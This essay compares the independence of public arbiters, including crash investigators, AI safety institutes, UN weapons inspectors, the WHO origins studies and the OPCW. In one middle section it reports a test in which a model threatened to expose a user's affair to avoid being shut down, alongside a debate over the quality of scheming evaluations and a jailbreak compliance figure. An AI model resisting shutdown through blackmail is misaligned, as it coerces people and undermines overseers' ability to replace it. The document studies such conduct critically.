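A government is an obvious candidate to appoint both the arbiter and the team that argues against the claim, because it can fund the work from taxes and make a developer hand over documents. But it also has policies to defend and many ways to influence a body it has created. Presidents and ministers appoint the body's leaders and may be able to dismiss them. They propose its budget, write its mandate and may insist on reading its reports before publication. They can also decide what it examines. If a minister sends an institute only Chinese models to test, even an entirely honest staff will find no faults in American ones.

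### The crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is the best-known attempt to limit this influence. When the board began work in 1967, it relied on the Department of Transportation for administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules and air traffic controllers might have contributed to a crash the board was investigating. Congress ended that conflict of interest with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which made the board a separate agency in April 1975.

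The president nominates the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, and no other agency may require approval of its testimony to Congress. The law requires the board to investigate civil aircraft accidents, so a government cannot stop it from investigating an embarrassing crash. The board can also compel companies to produce records and witnesses.

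The board cannot regulate transport, though it can write binding rules about its own investigations, such as when an airline must report an accident. It makes safety recommendations, and the transport secretary must reply to those addressed to the department but may reject them. Because the FAA writes the aviation rules, the board can criticise a rule without criticising its own work. Nobody may use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

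The board cannot employ a specialist in every aircraft and engine, so it borrows engineers from the companies and agencies involved, an arrangement called the party system. According to the NTSB, taking part is a privilege, and the board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants. The parties help gather facts, but the board's staff analyse those facts and its members vote on the probable cause. The parties' representatives sign an NTSB form promising that, in later lawsuits, their employer will not claim legal privilege over anything it received through the investigation.

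A manufacturer's engineers may be the only people who understand a failed part, and their employer may have to pay for the failure. Salon (1999) reported that many people thought the board's glaring weakness was its use of potential defendants as key sources. Defenders of the system said that every party had a conflict of interest and that the result was balanced. An engine maker, for example, has good reason to correct an aircraft maker that blames the engine. But this works only if the parties' interests differ, and both companies might prefer to blame the pilot. Critics complained that the board did too little to make companies disclose information that could implicate them.

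The board's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from RAND, an American research organisation. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) recommended strengthening the party system, modernising the board's methods and improving its training and engineering facilities. RAND saw an inherent conflict of interest in the party system, because it let companies assist in investigating crashes over which they were likely to be sued. RAND proposed keeping the system but adding experts from universities and government laboratories who had no stake in the result. The board also needed enough skill of its own to notice when a party was steering it.

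The board can punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, after Tesla published information about the crash without the board's approval. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. In 2024 Boeing briefed reporters about the investigation of a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft in flight. The board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's findings and said it would subpoena the records it needed.

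An investigator of an AI incident would need the developer's engineers just as much. The party system would work for AI only if the investigator could proceed without the developer's goodwill, as the board could with Boeing. The researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face could not have issued subpoenas if OpenAI had stopped cooperating.

### What remains of protection from dismissal

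For half a century, the law let the president dismiss a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 a White House official dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chair, in a brief email that gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. His term had more than a year and a half left. In February 2026 the Senate voted 50–45 to replace him with John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026).

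In March the White House also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the accusations. Such misconduct could have been grounds for dismissal under the old law, but it is harder for a president to invent grounds if he has to prove them.

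Brown sued, and in Democracy Forward's *Alvin Brown v Trump Complaint* (2025), his lawyers argued that Congress had meant to protect the board from presidential pressure and that this protection was constitutional because the board exercised no substantial executive power. Before a judge could decide, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) changed the law. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed her because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

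The Court ruled against her on 29 June by six votes to three. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he must be free to dismiss them. Voters can then, on this reasoning, hold him responsible for what the officials do. The majority added that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. The three dissenting judges replied that the Constitution contains no clause on dismissal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of law on independent agencies.

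In October, Judge Dabney Friedrich applied the ruling to the NTSB and dismissed Brown's case. She accepted that Trump had broken the statute but held that it could not override the Constitution, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She counted investigating accidents, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations among the agency's executive functions.

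Some officials still have protection against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, on the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. The Court left open the question of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that some offices may have no executive power, and cited a passage in a 1976 ruling that had let officials appointed by Congress keep purely investigative and informative powers.

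An AI arbiter that only gathered and published facts might rely on that passage. It would have a weaker case if it could also write rules or punish developers. Friedrich's decision makes even the fact-gathering arbiter's case uncertain, because she counted investigation among the board's executive functions. Congress could instead place the arbiter in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single fifteen-year term and whom the president cannot dismiss.

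Congress can also make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. On a five-member board with at most three members from one party, requiring four votes would mean that no party could decide alone. But a president who wanted to prevent a decision could leave the seats empty. The NTSB already needs three members to act, but all three may come from one party, so a president with a friendly Senate could run it with only members of his own party.

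Fixed terms used to slow such a change. If one seat in five falls vacant each year, a president who respects the terms appoints his third member in his third year, while one who can dismiss members at will could empty the board on his first day. In August 2026 the vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on 2 October. AVweb's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* noted that his departure would leave three members unless someone joined before then, so one further dismissal could have stopped the board's work.

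There is no evidence that either dismissal was a response to a finding, and the board still criticised a government agency after Brown's dismissal. In January 2026 it put much of the blame for a collision near Washington that had killed 67 people on the FAA, which had allowed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach. But members who consider a finding the government may not welcome will now know that the law no longer protects their jobs.

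The White House has already used the ruling against a body that oversees testers. The Election Assistance Commission accredits the laboratories that test American voting machines and certifies the machines. In July 2026, four months before the midterm elections, the White House cited the *Slaughter* decision in dismissing the commission's two Democratic members, according to *Trump fires Election Assistance Commission members ahead of midterms* (Erickson and Banco, 2026). The remaining Republican resigned, which left all four seats empty. If a federal body licensed private AI verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, the White House could dismiss its members on the same grounds.

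### The board that NASA appointed

An arbiter can reach an honest verdict without legal protection. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. That day NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board under a plan the agency had written after losing an earlier shuttle. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the board. NASA had written its charter, would provide its staff and would receive its report, which the plan aimed to have finished within about sixty days.

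Members of Congress objected that NASA was investigating itself, and some wanted a presidential commission instead. Gehman also pressed for changes, and O'Keefe revised the charter within weeks. The new terms gave the board control over its inquiry, let it hire its own staff, removed the deadline, and allowed it to release its report to Congress, the public, and NASA at the same time. O'Keefe added members from outside the government, including academics, and the board grew to thirteen. At Gehman's request, NASA also removed managers who had been responsible for the flight from the teams supporting the investigation.

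NASA still paid for the investigation and put the civilian members on its payroll. Critics disliked this arrangement, but it exempted the board from a law on open meetings and allowed witnesses to speak in private.

In August 2003 the board reported that a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas on re-entry. It had tested this explanation by firing foam at a wing panel, which broke open. The board found that engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not obtained them. It concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. It also criticised the White House and Congress for years of tight budgets and schedule pressure.

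NASA appointed and paid this board, and the board still blamed NASA. The changed charter probably helped, but so did the circumstances. Gehman did not depend on NASA for his next job, Congress was watching, and NASA could hardly fly astronauts again if nobody believed the report. An AI developer that commissions an inquiry into its own incident could copy the new terms, but may not face the same pressure to accept them. Outsiders also criticized the charter early, in the first two weeks, when changing it could still affect what the board examined.

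### The American institute's new mandate

The two best-known public arbiters in AI have less legal protection than the NTSB had even after *Slaughter*. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its leaders had no fixed terms, and it could not compel a developer to do anything. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release, and late that year it and its British counterpart published joint reports on models from both companies.

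In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. This last task is advocacy, and experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have taken a side find it hard to be neutral when asked for a neutral judgment.

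CAISI's first big public report after the change was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority.

The figures may well be right. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a sceptic can repeat the tests. But a government that chooses which models its institute reports on can promote a message that suits it, even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose the institute tests four American and four Chinese models, finds serious faults in two of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Its reports would be accurate, but readers would not learn that two of the American models also had serious faults.

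The centre continued its technical work after the change of name. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the United States was still a member of the international network of government institutes in 2026, and the network had also dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators builds on a NIST document about testing. Methods agreed with nine other members are harder for one government to manipulate than the choice of which model to test.

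### The British institute and the companies' consent

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment to Britain. The institute has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament. They did so in February 2025, replacing "Safety" in its name with "Security" and telling it to concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

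The same minister is responsible for the partnership with Anthropic and for the institute that tests Anthropic's models. This does not mean that the institute goes easy on Anthropic. But if it found a serious fault shortly before the government announced an investment by Anthropic, the institute's officials would at least know that the minister would prefer to hear about it later.

The institute also depends on the developers, because no law requires them to give it access. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. The following April, *Politico* reported that most of them had not yet let the institute do so. Access has improved since then, but a developer can still give the institute too little time or stop sharing models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all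 the bargaining power over evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change this. He was talking about outside evaluators in general, but his complaint also applies to a public institute without legal powers.

### Who oversees the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 gives the state an even smaller role. According to NPR, the companies promised to work with an outside auditor and to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. The accord has no legal force and lets each company choose its own auditor.

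The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The president can dismiss Clayton at will, and the accord gives Clayton no power to demand an auditor's report or to penalise a company that ignores one. An intelligence chief can read secret material that a developer would not give to a private evaluator, but people in that job are not used to publishing what they learn.

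### The European scientific panel

The European Union separates expert advice from enforcement. Its AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to sixty experts. The Commission selects them, but they may not take instructions from anyone. They must also be independent of AI developers and publish their interests.

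If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, and can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of these models.

The panel can use an alert to raise a subject that the Commission would have preferred to avoid, but the Commission decides what happens next. If it worried about a trade dispute with Washington, it could do nothing. A deadline for a public reply, like the one the American transport secretary has to meet, would make inaction more awkward without giving the panel power to punish anyone.

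| Body | Who appoints its leaders or members? | Can it compel evidence? | Who decides what it examines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The president, with the Senate's consent | Yes | The law, for aircraft accidents; the board, for many others |
| Columbia board | NASA's administrator | No | The board, under its revised charter |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | No | The Commerce Department, within what developers allow |
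| UK AI Security Institute | The science ministry | No | The institute, within its remit and what developers allow |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Only through the Commission | The panel, for alerts |

### A careful finding in a political argument

Governments and their advisers can also selectively use an arbiter they do not control. In July 2025, researchers at the UK institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers or users do not want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they argued that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. They compared the studies to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signing.

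David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, claimed the paper showed that the evaluations were based on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". His criticism had some merit for one famous study, in which Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the researchers closed off the model's other options one by one and wanted the demonstration to be "as shockingly harmful as possible". He added that the model could always have accepted its replacement.

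Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would try it. Suppose a model blackmails the user in 80 of 100 runs of a scenario, and that one in 100,000 real conversations resembles the scenario. If the model behaved the same way in those conversations, it would attempt blackmail about eight times in every million conversations overall. People can quote the 80% to alarm the public or the eight in a million to reassure it.

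Sacks's version left out two of the paper's qualifications. The researchers wrote that their criticisms did not apply to every study, and they praised the control condition in a December 2024 study whose lead author was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt said he felt that people were lumping his work in with the rest. The researchers also took the risk of scheming seriously, which was why they wanted better experiments. Weak tests leave the size of a danger unknown, but Sacks used their weakness to suggest that the danger was mostly publicity.

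The critique's credibility depends partly on what the institute stood to gain. The institute exists largely because of fear of dangerous AI, so a paper that weakens some of the evidence for that fear goes against its interest, which makes the paper more credible. But ministers had told the institute five months earlier to concentrate on security, and they might have welcomed scepticism about speculative dangers. The argument itself is a better guide than the institute's motives, because any reader can check whether the criticised studies had control conditions.

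An arbiter cannot stop a politician from quoting half of its conclusion, but it can make this more difficult by listing which studies met which standard. Such a list is harder to turn into a verdict on a whole field than a general complaint is. The arbiter can also correct a misuse in public, though this is awkward for civil servants when the person misusing their work advises the president of an allied country.

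### Legal powers against exposure to policy

A public body has some advantages over private evaluators. It has no client to lose, and it can have the power to demand documents and question staff, so a developer cannot punish it by withdrawing an invitation. Its scientists may also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons, which few private evaluators are allowed to see.

CAISI and the British institute have the last of these advantages but not the first. Because they rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, each developer has some of the influence over them that a client would have. Until lawmakers give the two bodies legal powers, they share much of the private evaluator's weakness and are also exposed to pressure from ministers, as other public bodies are.

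That exposure can make an arbiter harsher as well as more lenient. A government may prefer a reassuring verdict if it wants to attract investment, or an alarming one if it wants to pass a strict law. A change of government can suddenly reverse the pressure, as happened to the American institute in 2025. Private evaluators depend on donors or fees, but an election does not replace all their funders at once.

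Congress or a parliament could remove much of the pressure on an arbiter without protecting anyone from dismissal. It could require the arbiter to test every model above a certain size, as the NTSB must investigate aircraft accidents, so that no minister chooses which models to test. It could also fix the budget for several years and require the arbiter to publish its findings by a set date without anyone else's approval. A US president could still dismiss the arbiter's head, but the next head would have to test the same models and publish by the same date. The legislature would still have to protect the budget and mandate in later years, and the House of Representatives' vote to abolish the accounting board shows that legislative support can lapse.

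Having institutes in several countries also helps. If two of them test the same model, and each has a 60% chance of publishing a serious fault, the chance that at least one publishes it is 84%, provided they decide independently. They may not decide independently, because both governments may want investment from the same developer or may not want to offend each other. The developer's home government could also forbid the developer to share the model abroad. A foreign institute would then need that government's consent, much as international weapons inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect.

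## Inspectors who need the consent of the state they inspect

Iraq accepted UN weapons inspectors in April 1991 because it had just been defeated in Kuwait. The ceasefire required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors verify this on site. Over the next seven years Iraq hid documents and equipment, obstructed inspections and finally stopped cooperating. The inspectors reported to the Security Council, whose members wanted different verdicts. The United States favoured keeping economic sanctions on Iraq, while Russia and France increasingly favoured lifting them, which would have been easier if the inspectors had cleared Iraq.

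### Inspectors on loan

The first inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the plan for its successor (United Nations, 2000). Even its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, as he explained in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Yale-UN Oral History, 2000). Few people outside governments knew how to find a hidden weapons factory, so borrowing government staff was the quickest way to start. The commission achieved a good deal with them, including exposing in 1995 a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having.

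The arrangement also let a government secretly put its own operatives on the inspection team. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for three years without telling it. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations instead of having inspectors collect the tapes. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that intercepted the Iraqi army's microwave communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

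UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the system because the engineer told him so little about it. The US government eventually recalled the colonel. Because it employed him, it could remove him from an international body, much as Enron got a critical reviewer taken off its audit.

The account relied on unnamed officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly told an associate that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". American officials had said in January that any intelligence they received was a by-product of the inspectors' own work, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). When Gellman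 asked government spokesmen about the hidden antennas for his March article, they declined to repeat any categorical denial. Other charges are weaker, such as former inspector Scott Ritter's claim, reported by CBS News, that nine CIA officials on an inspection team might have organised an attempted coup in June 1996. Ritter did not provide proof of everything he alleged.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation that listened to the radios Iraq used to coordinate its hiding of weapons. That eavesdropping served the inspections, but it made the spying its leaders didn't know about harder to distinguish from legitimate work. The United States had long dismissed Iraq's claims that the inspectors were spies as propaganda. Gellman's evidence suggests that Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes and that some of the inspectors' technicians were spying. By the time this evidence was published,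 UNSCOM had already withdrawn, in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let it return.

### The redesign

In March 1999 a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim told the Security Council that inspections in Iraq should resume and should be, "if anything, more intrusive". It also recommended using UN employees instead of borrowed staff wherever possible, as Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled nuclear inspections, so the inspectors were largely reviewing themselves. Their support for more inspections is therefore unsurprising, but their advice on staffing implicitly criticised their own organisation.

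The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) that December. The United Nations plan for it changed several of the arrangements that had damaged UNSCOM:

- The UN hired and paid the staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government, and forbade governments to try to influence them.
- Governments could send intelligence to UNMOVIC but would get none back. It all had to pass through the chairman or one small office.
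- UNMOVIC set up and accredited its own network of laboratories to test samples.
- Inspectors had to report any refusal of access immediately.

Iraqi oil paid for all this through a small share of the export income that the UN controlled, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. Iraq could not withhold the money, and no single government could threaten to stop contributing. UNSCOM started on voluntary contributions but also drew on the oil money in its last years, so the change in who paid the inspectors' salaries probably mattered more than the move to oil funding.

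The new design had drawbacks. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, taking much of their knowledge with them. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, objected that the Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence by taking a larger part in its management. That is true, but UNMOVIC also depended less on the United States. An arbiter is better off depending on the Council as a whole than on one member, as long as the members continue to disagree, as they did about Iraq.

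UNMOVIC still had to borrow equipment. In early 2003 it was using American and French surveillance aircraft and expecting others from Germany and Russia. The United States was preparing an invasion that the other three countries opposed, so at least the lenders had no common interest in what the cameras showed.

### UNMOVIC's findings against the truth

Few arbiters have been tested as clearly as UNMOVIC. Its inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, while an American-led army was gathering nearby. After the invasion, the victors sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, to look for the same weapons with no Iraqi government to obstruct it.

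Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that his teams had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council*). They had found no banned weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent was unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council against assuming that Iraq still had it, though he did not rule this out. He also questioned satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot, which US Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Council nine days earlier as a sign that Iraq was clearing out weapons before an inspection. Blix said the two pictures were taken weeks apart and could just as easily show routine work.

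On 7 March, Blix reported that inspectors had found no mobile or underground biological weapons factories (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). In his final briefing in June, he said that UNMOVIC had seen no sign of a revived programme but had not been able to shorten the list of missing items (summarised in United Nations, 2003, *UN inspectors found no evidence of prohibited weapons programmes*).

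The table sets these reports beside the survey group's main conclusions, collected in the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004).

| Subject | UNMOVIC, February to June 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | A few empty warheads; a large quantity of agent unaccounted for, which might not exist | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; a small number of old munitions remained |
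| Biological weapons | No evidence of a revived programme; old stocks of anthrax unresolved | No direct evidence of a new programme after 1996; old stocks probably destroyed, but without full proof |
| Missiles | The Al Samoud 2 exceeded the 150 km limit and had to be destroyed | Iraq also had designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none in production |

UNMOVIC did not wrongly report any stockpile, whereas American intelligence had estimated that Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. UNMOVIC did miss some things. The survey group learned of the long-range missile designs and of undeclared laboratories where Iraq's intelligence service had tested poisons. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, all from before 1991. None of this amounted to the active programmes that other governments had described.

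The survey group's conclusions deserve trust because the government that sent it had gone to war expecting the opposite. They are incomplete because looters had emptied some sites and many of the prisoners the group questioned feared prosecution. Duelfer, who by then led the group, was also revisiting questions he had worked on at UNSCOM.

Any assessment of UNMOVIC's accuracy depends on what it claimed. It never told the Security Council that Iraq had disarmed, although Iraq mostly had. It reported that it had found no weapons and could not explain the gaps in the records. Its evidence supported that conclusion, and the Council's rules put the burden of proof on Iraq.

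### Why the report did not prevent the war

Blix asked for more time on 7 March, saying the remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". According to the United Nations record of the meeting, some members insisted that Iraq had still not decided to comply and had made its recent concessions only under threat of force. Blix thought the pressure had helped. Governments that wanted war could also quote the *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003), which had called the results of disarmament "very limited so far". The UN pulled its staff out on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

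A calculation with invented figures shows how a reader could accept Blix's findings and still believe that Iraq had stockpiles. An official who starts out 90% sure that Iraq has them, and who gives the inspectors an even chance of finding any that exist, should still be 82% sure after they find nothing. If a few more months would raise the inspectors' overall chance of success to 90%, and they still found nothing, the official should then be only 47% sure. The extra months would therefore change the official's estimate more than the first three did. But that only matters to someone whose decision depends on whether the weapons exist, and some of the war's supporters had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone.

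### The joint study in Wuhan

Armies at Iraq's border helped UNMOVIC get in. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had no comparable leverage when it asked China to help trace the origin of COVID-19. It could not enter the country or demand records without China's agreement. The United States was also putting pressure on WHO. In April 2020 President Trump suspended American payments to the agency, accusing it of favouring China, and his administration was promoting the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

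WHO sent two experts to China in July 2020 to negotiate terms of reference. The terms left the first round of studies to Chinese scientists, whose results an international team would review and build on. The terms did not provide for an audit of any laboratory. The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, and both halves had to agree on its report. One of the international members, Peter Daszak, ran an American organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the main laboratory under suspicion.

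The international members arrived in January 2021 and spent the first two of their four weeks in quarantine. They visited the institute for about three and a half hours. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for the raw records of the 174 known patients from December 2019 but had received only summaries. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese half, replied that Chinese law barred some data from leaving the country and that the visitors had been able to see it on site. Even if he was right, nobody could later check the team's analysis against the records.

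The report, published that March, rated four explanations. It called spread of the virus through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". On the day of publication, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined the laboratory theory extensively enough and that all the explanations remained open, in effect withdrawing the most quoted finding of a study that carried WHO's name.

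Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international half of the team, described the negotiations in a Danish television documentary that August. He said his Chinese counterparts at first did not want the report to mention a laboratory at all. Two days before the visit ended, the two sides still had no agreement. The Chinese side then agreed to let the report discuss the laboratory theory, on condition that it recommend no specific studies of it. He also said that one version of the theory, in which a laboratory worker caught the virus while collecting samples from bats, was among the likely explanations. He later complained that press reports had mistranslated him, though the documentary had recorded his remarks about the negotiations.

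The rating may still have been right, since scientists who had seen every record might also have judged an accident improbable. But readers could not tell how much of the published wording came from the evidence and how much from the bargaining. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

### A panel that could say it had been refused

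WHO then gave up on joint authorship. It chose a standing group of experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), from more than 700 applicants and published the proposed names for comment. The members served as individuals instead of representing their countries, and they began work in November 2021. Several had been on the team in Wuhan, so they were partly judging their own work.

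The text no longer needed Chinese approval. The group's first report, in June 2022, recommended further study of a possible laboratory accident. Members from China, Russia and Brazil disagreed, and the report recorded their objection in a note but kept the recommendation. A similar objection had shaped what the joint report could recommend the year before.

The final assessment, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), came out in June 2025. It judged that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. According to the accompanying statement (WHO, 2025), the group had not received much of the information it needed. China had not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at the city's laboratories.

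The members did not all agree. One resigned and three asked to have their names taken off the report, according to Global News. The other 23 of the original 27 then explained their reasoning in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, and repeated that no one could be certain without the missing data. The group had met in private, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, so outsiders could not see how it had weighed the evidence.

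SAGO could write its own conclusions but had no access to Wuhan, while the joint team had some access but had to negotiate its text. SAGO's verdict was less definite but more believable, because readers knew which information was missing and who had withheld it.

### The inspectorate that Russia closed

A powerful member state can get the head of an inspectorate dismissed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty banning those weapons. In 2002 the United States led a vote to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there and weakened the case for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

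Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to investigate further reports of chemical attacks. The mission could say whether an attack had involved chemical weapons but not who had carried it out. So in August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to name those responsible. By October 2017 it had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

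The last of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, complained that investigators had not visited the town and had relied on samples that others had collected. This was a fair criticism of the chain of custody, but the town was dangerous to reach, and samples that the Syrian government supplied had also contained sarin. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate on 24 October, two days before they reported on Khan Shaykhun. It blocked two more attempts at renewal in November, and the mandate expired.

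Russia had no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 the treaty's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself, exceeding the required two-thirds majority. The new Investigation and Identification Team reached its first conclusions in 2020. Syria refused to deal with the team, but could no longer rely on a single ally to abolish it. Moving an arbiter to a body with majority voting helps only if enough members want the arbiter to exist, however, and Bustani had lost his job by a majority vote in the same organisation.

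### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a suburb of Damascus that government forces were about to capture. Rescue workers blamed chlorine dropped from a helicopter. Syria and Russia said that rebels or rescuers had staged the scene. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before the OPCW's fact-finding mission had reached the site, so three powerful members had already committed themselves to blaming the Syrian government.

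In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed, and their internal papers leaked. Ian Henderson had studied the two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Brendan Whelan objected that the samples contained only traces of chlorine compounds, which might have come from household products. Toxicologists the OPCW consulted in June 2018 had doubted that chlorine explained how fast the victims collapsed. Whelan also complained that managers had rewritten a draft in ways that overstated the evidence, and that most of the team behind the final report had never been to Douma.

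An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found in February 2020 that Henderson and Whelan had broken the organisation's confidentiality rules. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that both men had missed most of the work, because the mission did much of its analysis in the seven months after Whelan left. Three outside engineering experts had concluded that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from a height. Arias also noted that the fact-finding mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, which Henderson came close to doing with his theory.

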